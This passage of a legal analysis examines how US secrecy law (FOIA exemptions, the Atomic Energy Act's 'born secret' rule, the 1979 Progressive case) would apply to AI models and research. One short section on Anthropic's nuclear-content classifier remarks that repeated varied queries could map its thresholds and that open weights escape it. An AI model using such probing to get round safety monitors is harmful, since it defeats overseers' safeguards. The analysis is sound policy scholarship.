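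Section 130 has two weaknesses for the invented case. It covers only data that the Defense Department possesses or controls, so the Energy Department cannot use it. It also does little to keep secrets from defence companies. In *Newport Aeronautical Sales v. Department of the Air Force* (2012), the appeals court in Washington upheld the Air Force's refusal to release aircraft maintenance manuals to a company that sells technical documents, but the Pentagon had a separate procedure for supplying such data to approved American contractors who accepted limits on its use.

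The Energy Department could also withhold a model under a different statute. When a national laboratory works with a company under a cooperative research agreement, federal law lets the department protect commercially valuable results from release for up to five years. That delay would be useful in AI, but it would be available only if the model came from such an agreement rather than from ordinary laboratory work.

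The fourth exemption covers trade secrets and confidential commercial information that the government obtained from a person or company. The Supreme Court made it easier to use in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), which concerned how much money stores received from food stamps. Companies no longer have to prove that release would cause substantial competitive harm. They need to show that they customarily and actually keep the information private, and perhaps also that the government promised confidentiality. The contractor's earlier training code would almost certainly qualify. Information that federal employees produced would not, because the government did not obtain it from outside. It is less clear whether the weights qualify, since the contractor made them with public money and the department may own them.

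The fifth exemption protects internal communications that the government could withhold from an opponent in a lawsuit. Its best-known part covers advice, drafts and recommendations that officials exchange before making a decision. A memo on whether to release the model would qualify, but the measured results of a training run generally would not, because judges distinguish opinions from facts. The protection for these deliberations ends after 25 years. In *Federal Open Market Committee v. Merrill* (1979), the Supreme Court recognised a limited privilege for the government's own commercial information, lasting until it awards a contract. An agency preparing to license its model might try to extend that ruling to the weights, though the Court's reasoning concerned bargaining positions more than finished products.

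Since 2016, when an exemption lets an agency choose whether to withhold a document, the agency has also had to show that it reasonably foresees harm from release. It must release any part of a document that it can reasonably separate from the exempt part. An agency can release a test report with the dangerous pages blacked out, but nobody knows how to do the same with a file of model weights.

### How closely judges look

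In a lawsuit, the agency usually submits sworn statements and a *Vaughn* index, named after a 1973 case, which describes each withheld document and gives the reason for withholding it. The requester has to argue for the release of documents he cannot see. Congress tried to reduce this disadvantage in 1974, when it overrode President Gerald Ford's veto and expressly allowed judges to read classified documents in private.

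Judges seldom overrule officials on national security in freedom of information cases. They usually say they lack the expertise to predict what a foreign intelligence service could do with a document. They give "substantial weight" to officials' detailed statements, and the appeals court in Washington asks whether the explanation is logical or plausible. In *ACLU v. CIA* (2013), however, that court rejected the agency's refusal to confirm or deny that it had any records on drone strikes, because the President and other officials had already discussed the strikes publicly.

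An official defending the hypothetical laboratory could easily write a plausible statement for withholding the weights of a model that can break into hospital networks. A statement for withholding a training technique that appears in published papers would be harder to write, and the citizen could attach those papers to his reply. The agency might still be able to withhold records about the technique, since its own use of it can be the secret.

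### Why "controlled" isn't an exemption

Agencies mark a lot of sensitive but unclassified material as "controlled unclassified information", a category that Barack Obama created in 2010 to replace more than a hundred different markings. The marking determines how staff must store and share a document. Under Obama's order, it does not by itself affect whether an agency must release the document, so officials who want to withhold it still have to find an exemption that applies.

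In *Milner v. Department of the Navy* (2011), the Supreme Court ruled by eight votes to one that the government could not use the second exemption, for internal personnel rules, to withhold information because its release would be dangerous. Lower courts had stretched the exemption to cover material that could help people evade the law. Glen Milner, who lived near a naval base in Washington State, had asked for maps showing how far an explosion at its ammunition store would reach, and the Navy feared that the maps would help an attacker. The Court suggested that the government classify such material or ask Congress for a new statute. Congress soon passed one that lets the Pentagon withhold some information about critical infrastructure.

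Officials who considered the hypothetical model too dangerous to publish but didn't want the burden of classifying it would face the same problem as the Navy. They would have to hope that a judge ruled that the weights were not a record, or that the contractor had a good trade secret claim.

### What an unclassified model would leave open

If a model built by civil servants were unclassified and no exemption applied, copyright would do little to help them control it. Federal law gives no copyright in works that government employees create as part of their official duties, so anyone who obtained the weights could copy and sell them. At most national laboratories, though, the staff work for the contractor, which can often obtain copyright with the department's permission. It isn't clear that weights can be copyrighted at all, because the numbers are set by a training program rather than a human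 author. Other statutes, such as the Bayh-Dole and Stevenson-Wydler Acts, encourage federal laboratories and contractors to move their inventions into industry.

The citizen could instead ask for mandatory declassification review of a classified document, but he can't also file a records request for the same document. The agency can decline if it reviewed the information in the past two years. Even if it declassifies the document, it can still withhold information under other exemptions.

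Congress has better access than the public. The act gives agencies no authority to withhold information from Congress, and members can see classified material without the clearances their staff need. A committee can demand the test results, hear officials in closed session and issue a subpoena if they refuse. The executive can still claim privilege or delay, and courts take a long time to settle such disputes. A member who writes without a committee's backing has much less power.

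These powers depend on who runs the committees. Democrats won majorities in both houses in November 2026, and *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes incoming chairs who have promised oversight of AI companies and their ties to the White House. Congress had already started asking in August why the Commerce Department's AI testing centre no longer published its assessments, according to *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (Associated Press, 2026).

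### The lawsuit over the White House framework

A current lawsuit tests several of these exemptions on an AI document. On 7 August 2026 the nonprofit Protect Democracy asked for records about the government's voluntary framework for reviewing AI models before release. *Freedom of Information Act Request for Records Relating to Federal Oversight* (2026) lists six categories of records. Three cover the framework's text, the companies involved and its legal authority. The other three cover the terms, participants and legal authority of GOLD EAGLE, a federal clearinghouse for reports of cybersecurity flaws. Protect Democracy sent the requests to the Office of the National Cyber Director, the Office of Science and Technology Policy, the Treasury, and the Commerce Department bureau that runs export controls.

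The cyber director's office replied that it would need more than 20 days because of limited resources, according to Protect Democracy (2026). The group sued on 1 September and asked the judge to order faster processing. Its lawyers say in the *Complaint* (2026) that they do not want the classified benchmarks or thresholds. They also cite an unnamed White House official who acknowledged in August that the framework was unclassified but said this didn't mean the administration would "broadcast them to everyone".

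The government released 132 pages within two weeks. *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026) found that officials had blacked out almost everything. The pages revealed little beyond the involvement of Michael Kratsios, who directs the science policy office, and Ethan Klein, the government's chief technology officer. More than 25 organisations from the left and right had asked the White House that month to publish the framework. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) notes that the administration largely left smaller and open-source developers out of its previews for companies.

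The two sides reached an agreement in September, but The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the administration then declined to produce the key documents. The most detailed account is Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026). In a letter of 30 October, the government withheld all 30 records it had found, 60 pages in total, after Protect Democracy had narrowed its request to four categories. The accompanying *Vaughn* index describes three kinds of record:

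- The framework itself is a seven-page document dated 31 July. The government claims the exemptions for classified information, for secrecy under another statute, and for internal communications.
- A seven-page draft executive order from May is the only record that the government cites for the programme's legal authority. It claims the exemption for internal communications.
- Twenty-eight emails and letters to AI companies name the "trusted partners" who may use a model early. The government claims the exemptions for classified information, other statutes and confidential business information, because it drew the names from companies' customer lists.

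The claim about customer lists looks fairly strong, since companies normally keep such lists private. The classification claim is harder to reconcile with the official's remark in August. Perhaps someone classified the framework after the request arrived, which the executive order allows if the right official takes part. The letter's prediction of "grave damage" to national security matches none of the executive order's three levels. That may just be loose drafting, but the judge could reasonably ask who classified the framework, when, and at what level.

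The other statute is the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which shields the threat indicators and defensive measures that companies share with the government. It seems unlikely to cover rules that officials themselves wrote for a review programme, unless the framework includes details that companies supplied.

For internal communications, the government relies partly on the presidential communications privilege, which protects advice to the President and his close advisers and can cover a whole document, including its facts. An agency can use it to withhold a record that contains the President's own deliberations, so Sam Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, who filed a separate request, was too categorical when he told The Daily Signal's *SCOOP* (2026) that the agencies involved do not have executive privilege. The draft order is a good candidate for withholding.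 The framework is a weaker one if companies already follow it, because courts have long refused to let agencies treat the rules they actually apply as deliberation.

The administration has made similar claims elsewhere. Freedom of the Press Foundation's *DOJ refuses to release Qatari jet memo* reports that the Justice Department took nearly 18 months to refuse to release a single legal memo about a jet that Qatar gave the government. The department cited the same privilege, along with attorney-client and deliberative process privilege. The Los Angeles Times' *Trump administration invokes executive privilege* (2026) reports that a White House official called withholding such advice standard procedure.

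Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on the framework exemptions by 6 November. Courts usually decide cases like this on written motions and the agency's sworn statements. The judge in this case could also privately read the seven-page main document in a few minutes.

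## The Atomic Energy Act and information that is secret from birth

Executive Order 13526 doesn't cover the private lab's discovery, because the discovery has no tie to the government. The Atomic Energy Act requires no such tie. Under the Act, data about nuclear weapons and nuclear fuel are secret until the Energy Department releases them, no matter who produced them. On the government's reading, a physicist who works out such a secret on her own may not show it to a colleague. No other American secrecy law goes this far without an official acting first, so the Act is the natural place to look for a power over independent AI researchers.

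### The definition

The Act calls the protected information Restricted Data. The definition, in section 2014(y) of title 42 of the U.S. Code, covers "all data concerning" the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, the production of special nuclear material, and the use of that material to produce energy. The Department of Energy's *Restricted Data* lists these three subjects in a glossary entry. Special nuclear material means plutonium, certain kinds of enriched uranium, and any other material that regulators formally add. The definition excludes only data that the government has declassified or moved to another category.

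The Act has almost none of the executive order's conditions for classification. The data need not belong to the government or come from a contractor. No official has to mark them, describe the damage that a leak would cause, or set an expiry date. The Act also covers what other countries know. Quist, in *Classification Under the Atomic Energy Act*, points out that Congress let officials remove information about foreign nuclear programmes from the category, which implies that it starts inside.

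### How Congress reversed the usual order

The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 made nuclear information secret from the moment it is created, whereas information is ordinarily public until someone with authority makes it secret. The reasoning was that a new nuclear discovery might be too important to leave unprotected until an official noticed it. Lawyers describe nuclear information as "born secret" or "born classified", although neither phrase appears in the Act. Congress never called Restricted Data "classified" either, but Quist infers that it is because Congress provided for declassifying it.

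The first draft of the Act, Senator Brien McMahon's bill of December 1945, left basic scientific information free and restricted only the related technical information. Witnesses doubted that anyone could separate the two, and one told the Senate committee that they run together "in indescribable confusion". Early in 1946, news broke of Soviet spying on atomic work in the United States and Canada. Congress already feared that the Espionage Act was too weak to protect atomic secrets, and the final version of the bill controlled nearly all information about atomic energy.

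At first the rule restricted few people outside the government's program. The government owned essentially all the fissionable material in the country and controlled the work from the uranium mine to the finished bomb, so new nuclear knowledge mostly came from its own laboratories. In AI today, companies control most of the work and produce most of the new knowledge.

The government kept nuclear information strictly secret from American industry for eight years. By 1953 companies wanted to build nuclear power stations, and President Dwight Eisenhower had offered to share peaceful nuclear technology with friendly countries. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 kept the definition of restricted data almost unchanged but made the data easier to release. The 1946 Act had let officials release data only if publication would not adversely affect "the common defense and security". Since 1954 they have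 needed to conclude only that it would pose no "undue risk". Congress also added industrial progress and public understanding to the reasons for spreading nuclear knowledge.

The 1954 Act did not expressly let companies see secret data for commercial purposes. In April 1955 the Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency that then ran the nuclear programme, introduced access permits, which let holders use Restricted Data about civilian applications in their own businesses. The commission also created a cheaper clearance, the "L", for people who needed only the less sensitive material, while full access still required a "Q". A similar arrangement would suit a government that wanted to share a secret AI model with chosen firms, because the firms could profit from the model while remaining bound to protect it.

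### Release, punishment and injunctions

Section 142 of the Act, in the U.S. Code's *Control of Information*, governs how information stops being Restricted Data. The Energy Department, which took over this job from the commission, must continuously review Restricted Data and declassify whatever it can publish without undue risk. If the data mainly concern the military use of weapons, the Defense Department must agree, and the President settles any disagreement. Officials can also move such data into a category called Formerly Restricted Data, which is still classified despite its name but which the military can handle with its ordinary clearances. Section 142 has no equivalent of the executive order's 25-year limit, so a weapon design from 1950 is still secret unless somebody has decided to release it.

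For decades officials understood declassification as final, because the Act lets the department restrict information only where a law authorizes it. Some came to regret what they had released between 1955 and 1978, and India's 1974 nuclear test added to their concern. In 1981 Congress let the department control some unclassified nuclear information, including certain weapon data it had already declassified. Since 2013 the department and the Pentagon have been able to move weapon design information from the Formerly Restricted Data category back to the stricter Restricted Data category.

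The Act defines its own crimes, mostly in two sections of the U.S. Code, *Communication of Restricted Data* and *Receipt of Restricted Data*. The crimes differ in who can commit them and what mental state they require.

| Offence | Who can commit it | Required state of mind | Maximum penalty in the section |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosing data, section 224(a) | Anyone | Intent to injure the United States or to give a foreign nation an advantage | Life in prison or a $100,000 fine, or both |
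| Disclosing data, section 224(b) | Anyone | Reason to believe that someone will use the data to either end | Ten years in prison or a $50,000 fine, or both |
| Acquiring data, section 225 | Anyone | Same intent as section 224(a) | Life in prison or a $100,000 fine, or both |
| Disclosing data to an unauthorised person, section 227 | Current and former officials, soldiers, contractors, licensees and their employees | Knowing, or having reason to believe, that the data are Restricted Data and the recipient is not authorised | $12,500 fine |

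Section 224 applies to anyone who has the data "lawfully or unlawfully", including someone who stole them, received them by mistake or had every right to them. The second part does not require intent to cause harm. But prosecutors must show that the defendant had reason to believe the data *will* be used against the United States or for a foreign nation's benefit, whereas the Espionage Act requires only reason to believe that the information *could* be used in that way. Section 224 also punishes attempts and conspiracies, but it does not forbid creating or keeping the data.

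The law is stricter for an insider at a nuclear laboratory. Under section 227, she breaks the law by disclosing Restricted Data to an unauthorised person, even if she believes that no harm will follow, though she risks only a fine. If she had reason to expect harm, prosecutors could also charge her under section 224.

Section 232 lets the government act before a disclosure happens. If the department concludes that a person "is about to engage" in a violation, the Attorney General can ask a court to forbid it. The judge must still find that a violation is coming, which should include finding a state of mind listed in section 224. Congress has not given the executive a similar general power for ordinary military secrets. The government has won an injunction under the Act against a publisher only once, in the *Progressive* case of 1979.

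### Rules that soften the statute

The Energy Department's regulations, in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Nuclear Classification and Declassification* (2018), are considerably less strict than the Act. New information counts as Restricted Data only if it fits the definition and its unauthorised release would reasonably be expected to cause undue risk. The department's classification director considers, among other things, whether experts already know the information, whether it would help a hostile state or terrorists to build a weapon, and whether the public would benefit from it. If the director has significant doubt, he or she must not classify it. As under the executive order, officials may not use secrecy to restrain competition or hide mistakes.

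The regulations also presume that detailed weapon designs are secret. They presume that neither basic science, which here includes mathematics and engineering, nor civilian power reactor technology is secret, except for uranium enrichment technology.

It is uncertain whether the department had the power to be so lenient. Quist criticised the first version of the rules, from 1998, arguing that information within the definition is already Restricted Data by law. In his view, officials can decide whether information fits the definition, and can then declassify it, but they cannot leave it out because they doubt that it needs protecting. The current rules partly meet this objection, since researchers must treat new information that fits the definition as secret until the director decides.

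Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Management of Restricted Data*, in force in August 2026, a leak does not by itself declassify anything, although the Department of Energy will consider declassification if the disclosure is authoritative or credible enough. People with access to Restricted Data may not confirm or correct what they read in public sources, because a comment could tell an adversary which version is right.

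In May 2026 the Department of Energy proposed in *Zero-Based Regulating* (2026) that these rules expire five years after the change takes effect unless the Secretary of Energy extends them. The department had also issued the change as a direct final rule, a shortcut for measures that nobody is expected to oppose. It withdrew that version on 9 July after critical comments, according to Foley & Lardner's *DOE Withdraws Direct Final Rule on Zero-Based Regulating* (2026), which left the ordinary proposal pending. If the rules expired, the data would remain restricted because the statute would still apply. Private researchers would be worse off, since they would lose the published presumption for basic science and the rule that officials must resolve serious doubt in favour of openness.

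### Private work before and after SILEX

Officials have asked outsiders to keep nuclear information secret since the early years of the Act. In March 1950 the commission objected to parts of a *Scientific American* article on the hydrogen bomb by the physicist Hans Bethe. The magazine cut several sentences and destroyed 3,000 copies it had already printed. In the 1960s the commission asked four companies to stop their research on enriching uranium with gas centrifuges, and they did. Bethe had helped build the first atomic bombs and the four companies held access permits, so neither episode is much evidence about people with no government connection.

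In 1976, John Aristotle Phillips, an undergraduate physics student at Princeton, designed an atomic bomb on paper from public sources. He wanted to show that an ordinary student could do it and that the government should therefore guard plutonium better. According to *AI "Born Secret"?*, an article on AI and the law by the Princeton researchers Zhang and Henderson, the government classified his work and made it illegal to distribute. Phillips had not signed a secrecy agreement or copied a secret document, so apart from the Atomic Energy Act, American secrecy law would have given officials no obvious way to control the paper.

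The best-documented use of this power on private work concerns SILEX (Separation of Isotopes by Laser Excitation), a method of enriching uranium with lasers. Under a long-standing rule, private researchers could study most new enrichment methods openly until the work showed reasonable potential to separate practical quantities of material, at which point the restrictions began.

Since 1998 the regulations have also required the Secretary of Energy or the deputy secretary to make the decision personally and in writing before the department classifies privately generated information as Restricted Data. The Secretary first made such a decision on 26 June 2001, for certain information about SILEX. Under the current rules the department must announce the decision in the *Federal Register*, the government's daily journal, but the notice can leave out the details and must be written to protect the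 private party's interests as well as national security.

SILEX shows that the department is willing to classify private research. It is much weaker evidence that a court would agree, because nobody challenged the decision. Silex Systems, the Australian company behind the process, was developing it with an American enrichment company, USEC, and needed the US government's cooperation to sell anything in the United States. A university group that wanted only to publish would have a stronger motive to sue.

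The requirement for the Secretary's signature also makes it unclear when the data became secret. If they were secret from birth, the signature in 2001 only confirmed this, and anyone who had described the process in May could have committed a crime. If the signature made them secret, they were not born secret. A prosecutor would be reluctant to charge someone for a disclosure made before the Secretary had decided, if only because it would be so hard to prove that the person had reason to believe the disclosure would cause harm.

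### Did Congress mean to bind outsiders?

The government's best argument is the Act's wording. Congress wrote "all data" without limiting the source, and section 224 applies to "whoever" has them. When Congress wanted to bind only insiders, as in section 227, it listed them individually, down to the employees of licensees, so its failure to do so in section 224 was probably deliberate. The Act also requires anyone who makes an invention useful in producing nuclear material or atomic energy to report it to the government, unless they file a patent application that describes it. This suggests that Congress expected private people to make nuclear discoveries.

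The opposing argument is that the government controlled almost all nuclear work in 1946, so Congress may have been thinking about spies and careless employees. The phrase "lawfully or unlawfully" fits someone who received a secret from its keeper better than someone who thought of it herself, and words like "entrusted with" and "declassified" suggest information that the government already had. The Act also tells officials to permit and encourage the spread of scientific information, and judges usually prefer a reading that avoids a conflict with the First Amendment.

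The text seems to me to favour the government, at least for weapon designs.

The narrower reading matters most in borderline cases, such as a reactor engineer's calculation that concerns "energy" but threatens nobody. No appeals court has decided the question, and the people whom officials asked to stay silent mostly complied. Even if the government won on the statute, it would still face the constitutional objection to prior restraints.

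### Why a general AI model falls outside

The Act does not make the invented model's weights secret, because nothing the model does concerns nuclear weapons, nuclear material or nuclear energy. The training recipe is not secret under the Act either. A method for cleaning data or cutting the cost of a training run works equally well for a model that answers tax questions, and the regulations presume that mathematics and engineering are unclassified even in nuclear fields. Neither the Energy Department's funding nor the weapons laboratory's role changes this. When the private lab rediscovers the technique, the Act gives officials no power to keep it secret. They would need a new, similar statute for AI research.

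The answer changes if the laboratory trains the model on secret weapon data, because the weights could then be "incorporating" Restricted Data, in the words of section 224. If the research engineer took them, she would face the Act's penalties as well as liability under her secrecy agreement. The citizen's request for the file would fail under the third exemption. But everyone who handled the weights would need the right clearance. A sensible department would keep the weapon data out of the civilian model and train a separate one for the weapons programme.

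Deliberately adding a little weapon data to bring the whole project under the Act would not work well either. The weights might become secret, but the training method would still be ordinary engineering, which the Act does not cover.

### Weights and outputs that carry nuclear secrets

A private model could also fall under the Act by accident. Zhang and Henderson argue that a model that explains how to build a nuclear bomb may well be communicating Restricted Data, even if it pieced the explanation together from public sources. They suggest that open weights might themselves be born secret if the public could extract nuclear information from them. If the developer keeps the weights private and can stop the model from revealing the information, perhaps only the outputs are born secret.

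The argument is strongest for open weights, because publishing the file gives everyone, including foreign governments, access to everything in it, and the developer cannot take it back. Zhang and Henderson suggest that perhaps only the weights attributable to the nuclear information would be secret. In practice, the restriction would apply to the whole file, as with classification markings.

It is less clear when a file "incorporates" a secret. A model that memorised a leaked document contains it in a fairly ordinary sense. A model that has learned physics well enough to work out the same answer is more like Phillips, and the Act made his paper Restricted Data but not Phillips. On that analogy, it would be lawful to release a capable model even if it were unlawful to pass on some of the answers it could produce. Zhang and Henderson treat systems that could reconstruct secrets through their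 own research as an open problem.

The Act can also apply to closed models, because each answer to a user is a communication, and Zhang and Henderson call safeguards added after training "fairly porous". They think there is a "high chance" that a developer would be liable for outputs synthesised from public sources, which seems too confident. A criminal case would need proof of intent or of reason to believe that someone will use the data to cause harm or to help a foreign nation. A company that has installed filters and answers millions of unrelated questions can plausibly deny both. An injunction against one particular kind of output seems more plausible.

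On state of mind, Zhang and Henderson reply that developers have publicly warned about nuclear risks from their models, as Anthropic did in October 2024. They add that the judge in the 1979 case seemed to infer the publisher's reason to believe from the danger of the information itself. But a developer can give a general warning about future models without knowing that a particular answer contains a secret. Section 224(b) would become a serious threat if government testers told a company that its model gives accurate weapon designs and the company published the weights anyway. Because liability depends on what a developer knows, the rule also gives careless developers a reason not to test their models.

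Developers can't easily find out whether their model holds Restricted Data. Text from the open internet may include leaked secrets, which are still legally secret, and the experts who could identify them aren't allowed to confirm anything to someone without clearance. Zhang and Henderson therefore want the government to publish thresholds and guidance on testing. Private talks with officials may work for a few large laboratories, but smaller developers will face the same problem without those contacts.

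### The nuclear-content classifier

Anthropic's work with the Energy Department is an example of such cooperation. In August 2025 the company announced that it had developed a classifier with the National Nuclear Security Administration and the department's national laboratories. The classifier is an AI system that separates worrying conversations about nuclear matters from harmless ones, such as students' questions about reactors. Officials gave Anthropic indicators of risk in a form they could share, so its engineers did not need the secrets behind them. Anthropic reported about 96 per cent accuracy in preliminary tests and said it was already running the classifier on conversations with its model Claude.

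That figure comes from the company itself, and the tests used artificial conversations, which are probably tidier than those of someone trying to evade detection. Even a small error rate matters if a single complete answer could do the damage. The classifier might also let anyone who sends it many slightly different questions learn roughly where officials draw the line. The rule against commenting on public information is meant to prevent that kind of confirmation.

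The arrangement was legally voluntary, and Anthropic did not need a ruling on whether Claude's weights or answers were Restricted Data. It depends on the developer keeping control of the model, because the classifier runs alongside Claude on the company's systems. If a model's weights were public, anyone could download them and run the model without the classifier.

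## The 1979 Progressive case

Anthropic chose to cooperate with the Energy Department, but in 1979 the editors of *The Progressive*, a left-wing monthly magazine in Madison, Wisconsin, refused to. The government went to court to stop them from printing an article about the hydrogen bomb. The article's author had no security clearance and had never had access to classified documents on nuclear weapons, so his position was much like that of the private lab in the invented case.

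### How Morland worked out the design

Howard Morland was a freelance writer and anti-nuclear activist who had taken five undergraduate courses in physics and chemistry. Morland (2005) recalled that he wanted a model warhead to illustrate his lectures. In January 1978 he asked a physics seminar in Alabama whether anyone knew the secret of the hydrogen bomb, and a student offered a hint. He followed it up in two encyclopedias, one of which had an article by Edward Teller, the physicist who had worked out the key idea with the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam in 1951. That spring *The Progressive* gave Morland an assignment and $500 for travel, and he took the unclassified tours of six of the seven factories in the bomb programme. He also interviewed five prominent experts, but says that none both knew the secret and was willing to help.

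Morland says he worked out the design in November 1978, when a veteran of the wartime bomb project made a short remark about one of the encyclopedia drawings. *The conundrums of atomic secrecy* (Wilson, 2021) also describes his sources as a mixture of encyclopedia articles and interviews with weapons scientists. Because he did not work entirely from published sources, and some of what he heard may have been classified, his work is a slightly imperfect example of independent rediscovery. However, the government's case did not depend on proving a leak.

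The magazine's managing editor, Samuel Day, sent the drawings to George Rathjens, a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. For years Rathjens had challenged his political science students to work out the secret, and none had succeeded. He passed the drawings to Washington.

### From the restraining order to the appeal

In *United States v. Progressive, Inc.*, the trial judge, Robert Warren (1979), wrote that Day sent the finished article to the Energy Department on 27 February 1979 and asked officials to check its technical accuracy. They concluded that a significant portion was Restricted Data. On 2 March an assistant secretary offered to help the magazine rewrite the secret passages. Its lawyer replied five days later that the magazine would publish unless the government promptly obtained a restraining order.

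The government sued on 8 March. The federal judge in Madison stepped aside because he was a friend of the magazine, and the case went to Judge Warren in Milwaukee. After a hearing on 9 March, Warren temporarily barred publication of any Restricted Data in the article. Erwin Knoll, the magazine's editor and a defendant, complains in *Wrestling with Leviathan* that Warren did this without reading the manuscript. Knoll's role makes his account partisan, but it is one of the most detailed.

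On 26 March Warren proposed mediation by a panel of two weapons scientists, two representatives of the media and a lawyer or retired judge. The two sides did not agree to it, and he issued a preliminary injunction, an order that lasts until a court can decide the whole case. The injunction covered only the technical passages. Morland and the editors had turned down security clearances because the required secrecy agreements would have prevented them from publishing. Their lawyers accepted clearances and then could not tell their clients what happened in the closed hearings.

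On 15 June Warren refused to lift the injunction, and the magazine appealed. Meanwhile other people were publishing similar material. Physicists at Argonne National Laboratory wrote to Senator John Glenn listing public sources for the supposed secret. The department classified the letter, but seven newspapers printed it, according to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *United States v. Progressive Inc*. Charles Hansen, a computer programmer who collected information about nuclear weapons as a hobby, sent a similar letter to Senator Charles Percy and gave copies to newspapers.

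Three appeals judges in Chicago heard the magazine's case on 13 September. Two days later the government obtained a restraining order to stop the *Daily Californian*, the student newspaper at Berkeley, from printing Hansen's letter. On 16 September the Madison *Press Connection* printed the letter in full. The Justice Department dropped both cases the next day. Its spokesman said the letter had exposed the three concepts the government was trying to protect (*Government drops nuclear secrets suit*, UPI story in The Daily Collegian, 1979). He also announced a preliminary criminal inquiry, which led to no prosecution.

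Knoll thought the government was losing and had expected it to look for a face-saving way out. There is some support for his view, since Morland says Hansen's letter contained obvious errors and that everyone was surprised to see the government treat it as decisive, although unnamed officials told UPI that the letter was more accurate than Morland's article. But an injunction against one magazine does little good once a newspaper in the same city has printed much the same thing, and the government could have recognized this without fearing defeat.

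The appeals court vacated the injunction on 28 September, more than six months after the first restraining order. *The Progressive* published the article in its November issue, and a month later Morland printed a full page of corrections.

### What the experts swore

Warren heard no witnesses, so no expert had to answer questions from the other side. He decided the case on affidavits (sworn written statements) and the lawyers' arguments. He also rejected a suggestion that he appoint his own panel of experts, saying it would only add to the conflicting opinions.

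*The Progressive* printed excerpts from the affidavits in its May 1979 issue. Three cabinet members supported the government. Secretary of State Cyrus Vance wrote that he had no scientific training and relied on the other officials for the technical facts. Hans Bethe, a physicist whose article the government had censored in 1950, gave the most important scientific statement. He wrote that Morland's text, despite some technical errors, correctly described how the weapons worked. He did not believe that the ideas were in the public literature, or that scientists outside the weapons programmes knew them.

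Several experts for the defence worked at government laboratories. Theodore Postol of Argonne argued that a physicist could quickly reach Morland's conclusions from Teller's encyclopedia article. Ray Kidder of the Livermore weapons laboratory knew the designs first-hand because he had helped review the laboratory's devices before the last American test series in the Pacific. The government kept most of his second affidavit secret. Five university physicists swore that the information was easy to deduce, although none could legally read Morland's article. Two had refused clearances on principle, and the Justice Department had not granted them to the other three before the hearing.

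The main disagreement was about what an outsider could work out. One defence witness pointed out in an affidavit that people who work with classified information may find it hard to judge what others can deduce without it. This is a good objection to Bethe, who knew the answer and might have overlooked how much the hints gave away. But it also applies to Postol, who knew the conclusion he was looking for when he reread Teller. The failure of Rathjens's students is modest evidence for the government, although a foreign weapons programme would not hire political science students.

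Warren sided with Bethe, whose affidavit he called impressive. One of his main findings, that the article was more comprehensive, accurate and detailed than anything in the public literature, repeats a sentence from the government's affidavits almost word for word. The finding could still be correct, but the repetition suggests that he had little independent basis for choosing between the experts.

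### Whether the Act covers publishing

Warren held, without giving a detailed reason, that the words "communicates, transmits or discloses" in section 224 of the Atomic Energy Act include printing something in a magazine. In the Pentagon Papers case eight years earlier, the trial judge in New York had read similar verbs in the Espionage Act more narrowly, partly because neighbouring sections of that law expressly mention publishing. Warren's reading is still reasonable, because "discloses" is a broad word that does not appear in that part of the Espionage Act.

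Three days before the injunction, *'Born Classified'* (Goodale 1979) pointed out that the government's theory was new in requiring neither a leak nor a decision to classify the information. James Goodale had been the *New York Times*'s lawyer during the Pentagon Papers dispute. Warren accepted the government's theory without discussing whether Congress had meant to cover data that private people produce.

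Warren's treatment of the defendants' state of mind is weaker. Knoll swore that he was totally convinced publication would benefit the country. Warren simply found that the defendants had reason to believe it would harm the United States or help a foreign nation, as the Act requires. He may have relied on the warnings officials gave the editors on 1 and 2 March. If such a warning is enough, the government can meet this requirement by contacting the publisher before publication.

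### Joining public facts

The defendants argued that all of Morland's information was already public. The government answered that facts from public sources can become secret when someone brings them together, if the combination would cause immediate, direct and irreparable harm. Warren largely agreed. He thought Morland had added something of his own by recognising which facts mattered, asking the right questions and making educated guesses. As a comparison, Warren cited the British physicist G. I. Taylor, who calculated the power of the first nuclear explosion from a photograph in *Life* magazine.

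The example also helps the defence. If Taylor could do this from a photograph, a foreign government could hire someone equally able, and the published photograph had already given the secret away. One defence affidavit predicted that if the government stopped this article, another reporter would soon write a very similar one. Hansen's letter appeared in print less than six months later, though he had the publicity around the case to help him.

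Warren also found that the article contained concepts that had never appeared in public, so he did not have to decide whether the government could stop an article made up entirely of published facts. In June he said that possibly two of the three key concepts had been available in March, but that the third had not. Knoll says the government later conceded that two of the concepts were public and claimed that Morland had got the third wrong. If so, the injunction protected one idea that the article described incorrectly. Morland says that much of what the government tried to suppress was wrong.

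### Saving another country time

Warren thought the article could help a medium-sized nation "move faster" towards a hydrogen bomb by avoiding dead ends. He did not think it would enable anyone to build one at home, and he accepted that a country would need a large industry and a team of skilled scientists. He noted that only five countries had the weapon 26 years after the first American test, and that physicists in the late 1930s had missed one elementary point for about a year. A government affidavit said that countries with hydrogen bombs had taken between two and nine years to develop them after their first ordinary atomic explosion.

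The defence experts replied that Morland had described a general principle and left out the engineering. One affidavit called the material "not nearly enough" for another nation to develop and manufacture such a device. Both sides may have been right, since learning a principle can save a weapons programme a year even if it is a small part of the work.

Judge Warren said the government had met Justice Stewart's test from the Pentagon Papers case, which asks whether disclosure would *surely* result in direct, immediate and irreparable damage. That test is hard to meet when the concern is that publication would save another country time. Warren found that publication "could" shorten the work of certain countries, but concluded that the damage "will" be direct and immediate. The harm depended on a foreign government deciding to build the weapon, succeeding, and then using it or threatening to.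 Even the cabinet members wrote mainly about an increased risk. On a strict reading of Stewart's test, the government should have lost.

Later events don't settle whether the prediction was sound. India claimed a hydrogen bomb test in 1998 and North Korea in 2017, but no public evidence links either to Morland's article. Wellerstein notes in *From classified to commonplace*, a history of the secret, that versions of it now appear in children's textbooks.

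### The disparity of risk

Warren's best-known argument was that wrongly stopping the magazine would seriously damage press freedom, but a later judge could correct that error. Nobody could reverse a nuclear war, which he might help to cause if he wrongly allowed publication. He called this difference the "disparity of risk" and ranked the right to life above freedom of the press, because people must be alive to exercise any other right.

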